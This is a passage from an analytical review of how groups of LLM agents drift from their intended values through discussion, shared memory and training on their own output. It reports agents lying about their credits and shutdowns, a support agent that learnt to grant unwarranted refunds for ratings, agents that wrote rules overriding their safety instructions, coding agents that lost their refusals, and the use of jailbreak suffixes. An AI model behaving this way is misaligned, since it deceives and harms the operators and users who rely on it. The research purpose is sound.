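Answers to standard questionnaires are also an imperfect guide to how a model will act. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares answers to a 40-item values questionnaire with choices in everyday scenarios, and reports only a modest match, in people as well as in models. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) had models write dialogue for 4,941 scenarios. The dialogue often departed from the models' stated values, even when the models reasoned explicitly about those values.

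An agent may also say something different in a group than it says alone. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) draws on an old distinction in psychology between going along with a group to gain acceptance and believing that the group is right. Only the second normally changes people's private opinions.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) placed 20 agents in each of 100 scenarios, such as a staff meeting about a return to the office. The prompts told 16 of the agents that they privately opposed the policy and wanted to fit in. Depending on the model, between 64% and 94% of these opponents did not object in public. Removing both the prompts to fit in and the suggestion that others supported the policy lowered the range only to 52% to 92%. However, the agents gave their private opinions before the discussion, so some may have changed their minds during it.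 The scoring also counted neutral remarks as conformity. Even so, a transcript in which every agent supports a policy is weak evidence that the agents would support it elsewhere.

Stated opinions are of some use as evidence, because they often change together with conduct. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had models from different developers debate moral dilemmas and requests that one model would accept and the other refuse. The agents had no personas. Before and after ten rounds of debate, the researchers asked each agent for its view and gave it a task in which its choice of tool implied a view. The table shows how often the stated views and the tool choices changed.

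| Model | Stated view changed | Choice of tool changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% |

A survey would have overstated the change in conduct for three of these models and understated it for Claude-4-Sonnet. In tests of one-sided persuasion lasting two to ten rounds, stated views changed early, while conduct changed more the longer the conversation went on.

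These results support the claim that discussion can affect conduct, but they leave other parts of the argument open. The percentages count a change in either direction, whether an agent went from refusing a dangerous request to accepting it or from accepting to refusing. The agents also still had the discussion in their context when they chose a tool, so the experiment does not show that any effect lasted. Geng and colleagues also did not compare agents that debated with agents that answered twice without debating.

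### Values that agents never adopted

An agent can lose a set of values only if it has first adopted them. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, separated adopting values from losing them. They built about 1,200 personas from respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs, and ran about 4,000 conversations using three models. Each persona had a position on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and family, to secular-rational values, such as science and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, trust and creativity.

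Pairs of agents discussed topics such as water limits for farmers or the retirement age. After each conversation, a summary of what had happened and how it might affect the agent's values was added to the agent's memory. Each agent had about six conversations on average. Another language model then judged each agent's values from its statements, once for the first two conversations and once for the whole history.

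| Model | Expressed assigned values at the outset: strict count | Lenient count | Drifted later: strict count | Lenient count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

The strict count requires a persona to lean clearly in its assigned direction, while the lenient count also accepts a balanced position. On the strict count, more than half of the personas failed from the start to express their assigned values, and only about 2% to 7% drifted later.

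An experimenter who compared only the assigned values with the final ones would have seen a large change. With Gemma, the share of personas that were both traditional and focused on survival rose from 10.3% as assigned to 39.2% at the end. Atif and colleagues attribute such distortions to repeated interaction, but the drift they measured is too small to explain a rise of that size. Most of the rise must have appeared within the first two conversations.

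The way a persona spoke seems to have mattered more than who it spoke with. Personas instructed to be persuasive had three to five times the odds of failing to express their values. When Atif and colleagues removed age, religion, occupation and other personal details from a smaller set of 82 personas, GPT-4o's strict score rose to 71% and Gemini's to 68.3%. Part of that improvement may come from the choice of personas. The smaller set covered all combinations of values evenly, so it probably contained fewer personas with middling values, which were the hardest for the models to play.

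The low drift figures also need caution. The prompt told agents that values are deeply ingrained and change only with time and repeated engagement, which would discourage drift in any model. The judgement of the whole history included the first two conversations, so the two measurements overlapped by about a third for a typical agent. Agreement between the judging model and two human readers was only 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experiment also had no control condition without discussion.

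Atif and colleagues paired partners at random across cultures, so their study doesn't test like-minded clusters. The study is still relevant because an operator can easily mistake a failure to adopt values for a loss of them. If the insurer audits its agents only after a month and finds them too harsh, it may blame the shared board when the agents had in fact misread their brief on the first morning. The insurer could then make them less harsh by rewriting the brief, but not by closing the board.

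### How like-minded company can protect intended values

If an agent starts with the values its operator intended, outsiders with other values can only move it away from them, while peers that share its values give it no reason to change. The worry about clusters assumes instead that outside influence keeps agents close to the intended values. Suppose that, in the earlier example of two clusters of averaging agents that start at 30 and 70, the first cluster's operator wants 30. Its agents stay at 30 if they have no contact with the other cluster, but any lasting contact eventually moves them to 50 if they have no attachment to their starting opinions.

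In such a case, mixing the two groups causes the drift, even though an observer would see both becoming more moderate. An insurer that let claimants' agents post on its board might get fairer decisions, but its own agents might also gradually stop looking for fraud.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about conduct. It placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns for up to 15 days. The agents had lasting memories, and each town had a town hall and rules against theft, violence and arson. Four of the towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The table shows rule violations as a share of all actions.

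| Model | Town with one model | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Claude agents broke no rules in their own town and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town, which fits the idea that living with like-minded agents protected them. But one agent committed all three violations, and agents living among thieves and arsonists also face provocations that agents in a peaceful town do not. Grok agents behaved far better in the mixed town than in their own, but their own town died out within four days, so that comparison is between a short, violent period and a longer one. The figures come from one representative run of each town, although Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs were similar in general character.

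An agent can also be influenced by different agents through records of their work. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes agents told to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. Recent models kept to that goal under direct pressure, but when their context came from weaker agents that had already drifted from it, they often drifted too and did not correct it. An insurer that added a few cheaper agents to its board could run this risk even if it left the other forty unchanged.

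A cluster of like-minded agents protects the intended values only if the agents hold those values to begin with, and if neither the model's own position nor the discussion itself moves them away. The results of Atif and colleagues are a reason to check the agents' starting values before relying on this protection.

### When the cluster shares an error

Suppose all forty agents take "watch for fraud" to cover anyone who claims twice in a year. Each agent's notes confirm the others' reading, and nobody on the board points out that honest people often claim twice after a bad winter. The cluster makes this mistaken reading as hard to change as a correct one would be. Because the agents agree, there are also no disputes to alert the insurer.

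The Claude town recorded no theft, violence or arson, but it had the most confirmed deception of any town, although the rules prohibited that too. In 18 cases, agents told others that they had run out of credits and would shut down when the town's accounts showed that they still had some. Residents rarely opposed one another in public matters, casting 98% of 332 votes in favour of proposals. The two Claude agents in the mixed town had no confirmed deceptions, whereas two agents would have had three or four at the Claude town's rate. This is only weak evidence that living among other models helped.

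People are also more likely to accept an error from their own group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites a 1990 experiment in which 32% conformed to an obviously wrong answer when nobody mentioned groups, 58% when it came from their own group, and 8% when it came from a rival group. If agents behave similarly, a rival team may be better at resisting a cluster's mistakes than at correcting them, because the cluster would discount the rival's objections too.

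A shared error counts as value drift only if it arose during use. If every agent misread the brief on the first day, they never adopted the intended value and so did not drift, but if one agent's misreading spread to the others in the third week, the others did. More contact with outsiders would help in both cases, but would do harm if the cluster had been right. An operator therefore has to measure how far agents are from the values it intended, as well as how far they have moved.

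### Measuring value drift

Let $v$ be the conduct that the operator intended and $y$ the conduct that it observes. The effect of discussion on drift is then

$$E = |y_{\text{discussion}} - v| - |y_{\text{control}} - v|$$

where the control agents do the same work for the same time without hearing any others. A positive $E$ means that discussion left the agents further from the intended conduct than they would have been alone. A negative $E$ means that it protected them.

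The insurer could prepare a set of honest claims and record how many its agents query. It accepts that they will query 5%, since some honest claims look odd. With invented figures, the results might be:

| Measurement | Honest claims queried |
|---|---|
| Intended by the insurer | 5% |
| Before the agents read any notes | 8% |
| After a month alone | 11% |
| After a month with the shared board | 17% |
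| Immediately after the insurer removes the board | 12% |

The agents were 3 points too harsh at the baseline, before any discussion, which is a failure to adopt the intended value. A month of work without peers adds another 3 points. The effect of the board, $E$, is 12 − 6, or 6 points. An auditor who checked the agents only at the end of the month would have found them 12 points too harsh and could have attributed all 12 to the board.

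The control has to match the discussion in everything except the other agents. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), control agents reconsider their estimates without seeing a peer's message. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) uses a "sealed monologue", in which agents go through the rounds without hearing one another, which also controls for the effect of writing. Discussion there did not consistently bring the agents closer to a real panel of citizens than the monologue did. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) instead shows a control agent the same answer without attributing it to anyone. To attribute a change to the cluster rather than to discussion in general, the insurer would also need a comparison team that reads an equally busy board with notes from different kinds of agent.

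Controls matter as much for conduct as for opinions, because agents can drift during long tasks. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift, measures how far agents depart from a neutral baseline when other goals compete with their own. All the agents drifted more in tasks that combined adversarial pressure with a need to adapt over a long period. *ValueFlow* (2026) presents a way to trace the influence of peers by altering the values expressed at one point in a network, then separating how readily each agent responds from how the network's structure spreads the change.

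Behaviour should be measured on tasks that resemble the agents' real work, and the agents should also be surveyed. A survey can reveal a change that the tasks missed, and a mismatch between survey answers and behaviour is itself informative. The insurer should also compare decisions claim by claim, because an agent could keep querying 5% of honest claims but switch from odd-looking ones to those from a particular neighbourhood.

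Removing the cluster shows where a change is stored. In the invented example, the figure falls from 17% to 12%, so most of the board's effect depended on the agents continuing to read it. The remaining percentage point of the effect would have to come from the agents' own memories, and clearing those as well would test this.

Agents that recover on their own can still be a lasting problem in a group. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) had 50 agents without memory choose between two opinions, one agent at a time, after seeing what all the others currently supported. When the question was how to classify gender, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their minds, and the original 50 switched to the side opposite the one they chose when they started evenly split. They stayed there after the 35 were removed.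 When the question was about renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

De Marzo and colleagues call the switched state misaligned because it goes against the group's own tendency, but that tendency may not be what any operator wants. Nothing inside the agents had changed. The group's current opinions kept each agent at its new opinion, and an agent questioned alone would give its old answer. If this happened to a working team, an operator that interviewed the agents separately would find nothing wrong, so it needs to test them both alone and in the group.

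## Whether isolation from outsiders wears away safety training

A cluster of agents that share a mistake can keep it for as long as nobody outside corrects them, even if none of them becomes more extreme. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of agents that keeps learning from itself without outside correction must also lose its safety training, however well its members behave at the start. They present this as a trilemma in which a society of agents cannot keep improving itself, be completely isolated and stay safe all at once.

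### The argument from lost information

Wang and colleagues treat an agent as a probability distribution $P$ over all the texts it could write. They define safety as a second distribution, $\pi^*$, which gives each text the probability it would have if the agent met human safety standards exactly. Nobody can write $\pi^*$ down or sample from it, so they use it only as a reference. Nearly all of its probability falls on a set of safe texts.

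Self-evolution is a repeated cycle. The agents together write $N$ texts, which they may filter by their own criteria. Each agent then trains on those texts, adjusting its weights to make them as probable as possible. Isolation means that the safety standard has no further influence on the cycle:

$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \pi^*) = P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t)$$

Here $\Theta_t$ stands for the weights of all the agents in round $t$. In words, someone who knows the agents' present weights could not predict their next weights any better by also knowing the safety standard. Whatever the weights contain about the standard must have got there before the cycle began. It follows that

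$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*; \Theta_t)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much the weights reveal about the standard. The same holds for a photocopy of a photocopy, which can lose detail but cannot recover any that the previous copy lacked.

The next step explains how the detail gets lost. Let $A$ be a kind of safe text, such as refusals to explain how to build a bomb, and let $P_t(A)$ be the share of the agents' output that belongs to it. The chance that none of the $N$ texts does is

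$$(1 - P_t(A))^N \le e^{-N P_t(A)}$$

If the agents write 10,000 texts, a behaviour that appears in one text in 1,000 is almost certain to be included, since the chance of missing it is about 1 in 22,000. A behaviour that appears in one text in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent. When it is absent, nothing in the training texts directly maintains it. Wang and colleagues assume that if nothing similar appears either, the behaviour's probability falls by at least a roughly fixed proportion. This makes the behaviour more likely to be absent again, and so to fade further.

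Finally, they measure how far the agents are from the standard by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \| P_t) = \sum_z \pi^*(z) \log \frac{\pi^*(z)}{P_t(z)}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions match, and it is large when the agents rarely write texts that are common under the standard. When one kind of safe text becomes less likely, its probability shifts either to unsafe texts or to other safe ones. Wang and colleagues argue that the divergence grows in both cases, and they call this growth a decline in safety.

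### What the premises leave open

The inequality for mutual information rules out an increase in mutual information but allows it to stay the same. The argument for a decline depends on the assumption about fading and on some safe behaviours already being very rare in the society. Wang and colleagues' formal conclusion is therefore that isolated self-evolution "typically moves toward" degradation, although their abstract calls a safe society of this kind impossible.

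Losing information about a standard is also different from breaking it. An agent that did the exact opposite of what the standard required would break it but retain all the information about it. An agent that refused every request would reveal almost nothing about which requests the standard allows, but would do little harm.

The divergence has a similar problem. Suppose a model gets many requests about dangerous chemicals, and the ideal is to refuse half of them and give careful help with nearly all the rest. In this invented example, the model that is much further from the ideal is also much safer:

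| | Refuses | Gives careful help | Gives unsafe help | Divergence from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0 |
| Model that is often unsafe | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.18 |
| Model that refuses nearly everything | 99.9% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 3.06 |

An operator would have reason to dislike the second model, which is almost useless, but not because it is dangerous.

The assumption about fading applies to unsafe texts as much as to safe ones. A society that never discusses bombs produces neither refusals to explain them nor explanations of them. If both become rarer, the share of bomb requests that the agents would refuse need not change. Predicting unsafe conduct requires showing that refusals fade faster than the explanations they prevent. This may well be true, since a model could acquire its knowledge of chemistry and its habit of refusing at different stages of training,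 but the proof does not establish it.

The theorem does not apply to the insurer's forty agents, because their weights never change. One could extend the first inequality to them by counting their notes and memories as part of their state, but that state would also include the fixed weights, so the information the weights hold about safety could never be lost. The agents might still behave less safely, since what a model reads affects how it uses what it has learnt, but only an experiment can show whether they do.

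The insurer's brief is harder to classify. If it is part of the agents' state and they cannot edit it, the society can be isolated by Wang and colleagues' definition and still never lose the brief's content. If the insurer supplies the brief anew in every session, the society is not isolated. In both cases, the argument gives no reason to expect the content to disappear.

However, a brief that never changes can't settle new questions about its own meaning. An agent told to "watch for fraud" can't learn from that instruction alone whether it was right to query a particular claim, but a human investigator's ruling on the claim would settle it. New claims also arrive from outside every day, but they correct the agents only if they carry some information about what the insurer wants.

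### The experiments and the Moltbook cases

Wang and colleagues tested their prediction on two small societies of agents running on Qwen3-8B, an open model. In the first, a questioner wrote problems, a solver trained on them, and the questioner then trained on the solver's results. In the second, agents discussed topics with one another and stored summaries in memory. Over 20 rounds, the researchers tested the agents with 50 harmful requests, using an attack that adds a string of characters designed to defeat a model's refusals. They also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

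In the society that retrained its members, the attacks succeeded more and more often. The answers' average harmfulness rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale, and truthfulness fell. In the society with a memory, harmfulness rose less but truthfulness fell more steeply.

These results fit the prediction, but they are weak evidence that isolation caused the decline. Wang and colleagues report no comparison society that learnt in the same way but also received outside correction, so the learning itself may have caused it. The agents' starting score of 3.6 also means they were already giving quite harmful answers under attack, so the experiment did not show a safe society becoming unsafe.

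The societies may not have been isolated either, because Wang and colleagues built them on two published frameworks that use outside information. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) gives both the questioner and the solver an external search engine. *EvolveR* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets agents search outside sources and rewards them for matching known correct answers. It also updates the agents' weights, so it is not purely a memory system. Wang and colleagues may have removed these features, since they describe their societies as closed.

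They also present posts from Moltbook, the forum for agents, as evidence of decline. Some agents took up an invented religion called Crustafarianism and wrote doctrines for it. Others discussed a plan to destroy human civilisation, and some added details. These cases show what the predicted decline might look like, but Moltbook was not a closed society. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, classified agents by the regularity of their posts, because an agent running by itself checks the site on a schedule, while a person can prompt it at any time. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, and 54.8% posted so irregularly that a person was probably involved. Li also found strong signs of human prompting behind most of the site's religions and its manifestos against humanity.

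Some of the cases can also be interpreted more favorably. In Wang and colleagues' example of collusion, one agent posted a secret access key in a thread. Others joked along, but they also warned that nobody should use the key and that its owner should replace it at once. Li and colleagues also found that agents on Moltbook hardly adapted to one another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were wearing away each other's safety training.

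### Three ways for a cluster's influence to last

Even if the theorem fails, a cluster could cause lasting harm. Its influence could persist in a long context, a stored memory, or the weights of a model later trained on the agents' writing.

A context is the least durable of these, though it can have a large effect while it lasts. The agents in Flint and colleagues' naming game remembered only five encounters, yet groups of them reversed some of the model's preferences. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues saw claude-opus-5 agents give up stances in discussion that they had kept when alone. A group's habit can also outlive any one agent's context if sessions overlap. If the insurer restarted its agents one at a time, each restarted agent would read what the others were writing and might pick up the same habit.

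A stored memory can change an agent's behaviour for much longer, and the best evidence comes from agents that had no peers. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software tasks and save the strategies it learnt, while its weights stayed fixed. Before the tasks, it refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

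In another of their experiments, a customer-service agent learnt from its ratings over 100 simulated rounds. Its conduct was stable until about round 60, then suddenly became much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. This resembles the insurer's situation and counts against the idea that isolation is the main danger, because the agent was in constant contact with outsiders. Their feedback misled it because the customers and the company wanted different things.

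*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools with otherwise identical agents that could not. The agents acted as personal assistants, and their weights did not change. The rewriting agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and the fixed agents failed none. Part of this difference comes from how the tasks were selected, because the researchers searched for tasks on which the fixed agent behaved safely and the rewriting agent did not. Across all the task versions tried in this search, the rewriting agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the fixed agents failed 833 (24%). This second comparison is fairer, but it still comes from a search for failures.

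The failures often came from a rule that had been useful once. One agent made a tool that hid private details only if the user asked. Other agents wrote themselves rules containing words like "always", and these tended to override the safety rules at the top of their instructions. On a shared board, such a rule could reach forty agents instead of one. This seems a likely way for a cluster to make the failures worse, but neither study tested it.

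The loss of safety lasts longest when it comes from later training, because clearing an agent's memory does not undo that training. Shao and colleagues found that models became less safe after training on tasks they had generated themselves, even when the tasks contained nothing harmful. In two models they followed over 200 training steps, the decline accumulated gradually.

Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, tested how training on text written by other agents affects a model. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, on about 232,000 Moltbook posts at three strengths, ranging from one pass over the posts to three. For comparison, they trained the same model on an equal number of Reddit samples. They measured each trained model's accuracy on TruthfulQA and had another model score its answers to open-ended questions for alignment, out of 100.

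| Training text | Strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 36.6% | 93.1 ± 3.7 |
| Moltbook | Low | 23.1% | 90.6 ± 3.9 |
| Moltbook | Medium | 21.2% | 80.0 ± 15.3 |
| Moltbook | High | 18.7% | 92.5 ± 6.6 |
| Reddit | Low | 20.9% | 92.5 ± 4.1 |
| Reddit | Medium | 21.3% | 75.0 ± 16.8 |
| Reddit | High | 21.4% | 86.9 ± 2.6 |

Training on Reddit posts also made the model less truthful, so there is little sign that Moltbook text is special. Accuracy kept falling with more training on Moltbook but not on Reddit, and the final gap of 2.7 points could be a real difference. However, that gap is about 22 questions out of 817, and Brach and colleagues used only one base model. Alignment scores dipped sharply only at medium strength, where the margins of error are very wide, and the model with the most Moltbook training scored about as well as the original, although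 the paper describes the decline as consistent.

Training on Reddit text, which was presumably written mostly by people rather than agents, reduced the model's truthfulness about as much as training on Moltbook text did. This makes it harder to blame isolation for the fall in truthfulness that Wang and colleagues observed. It is unclear whether social media text caused the fall or whether any large body of loosely related text would have done the same. Moltbook's agents also have many different owners and purposes, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the insurer trained a model on a month of notes from forty agents with the same brief.

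### What operators can do

Operators could restate their instructions, and some evidence suggests this helps. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. A reminder about a specific decision had a larger effect. Agents choosing whether to adopt software from the internet rejected projects with hidden malicious code 7% of the time with one model and 3% with another. After researchers told them to refuse unsafe projects, both rates rose to about 69%.

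These tests involved single agents. In Probine and colleagues' debates, agents gave almost no weight to their starting opinions despite constant reminders, so repeating a brief may be less effective in a group. Das and colleagues' results suggest that an operator should also look for and delete stored rules that conflict with the brief, though the researchers did not test this.

Outside correction is the remedy that follows most directly from Wang and colleagues' argument. They suggest having a person or a program check what agents write before other agents learn from it, returning the society to an earlier safe state when it drifts, adding outside data, and deleting some of the agents' memories. They tested none of these, and some could backfire. For example, deleting the oldest memories, as they propose, may remove the ones that date from before any drift.

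Das and colleagues had some success with a program that monitors single agents, reading an agent's reasoning and blocking answers that seem likely to cause harm. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst when the fault lay in a tool the agent had made, because the agent's reasoning could then look harmless.

The most useful outside information for the insurer would probably be investigators' rulings on a random sample of claims, posted on the board. The refund case is a reason to prefer these rulings to customer ratings. The insurer could also keep dated copies of the board and restore the last copy with which its agents handled a set of test claims correctly. Both ideas follow from the argument but are untested.

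If an operator has already trained a model on its agents' output, further safety training may restore only part of the lost safety. In one of Shao and colleagues' models, it raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level.

There is firmer evidence for testing models in groups before choosing one. Flint and colleagues' groups sometimes departed from a lone agent's preference, and the differences between models in Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues' experiments were fairly stable, so an operator can learn something from a trial with a realistic number of agents. No one in these studies checked whether a model chosen this way drifts less over months of real work.

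Mixing agents is a riskier measure. Okawa combined copies of one model running at different sampling temperatures. They showed less bias and got better results than copies at a single temperature, both in choosing shares and in judging answers. This supports varying the copies, but they still have the same blind spots. Adding a different model might expose those, but it might also add its own bias. In the simulations in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026), a minority of agents that never gave up their extreme opinions shifted the opinions of the others. With Llama 3.2, the shift was faster than the Friedkin-Johnsen model of opinion change predicts for the same proportion of biased agents. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues used only one model in each group, so their results do not show which model would prevail in a mixture. An operator that wants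 to mix models should test the mixture as a group too.

Comparing agents with isolated copies can show an operator which of these measures it needs, though it does not itself prevent drift. Researchers already use such copies as experimental controls. The insurer could run two sets beside its main team, one with private notes only and one with no notes. If the agents with private notes drift as far as those with the shared board, memory is causing the drift, and separating the agents would not help. Another team, with the same board plus the investigators' rulings, would test whether outside correction makes a difference. Wang and colleagues' experiment did not include that comparison.
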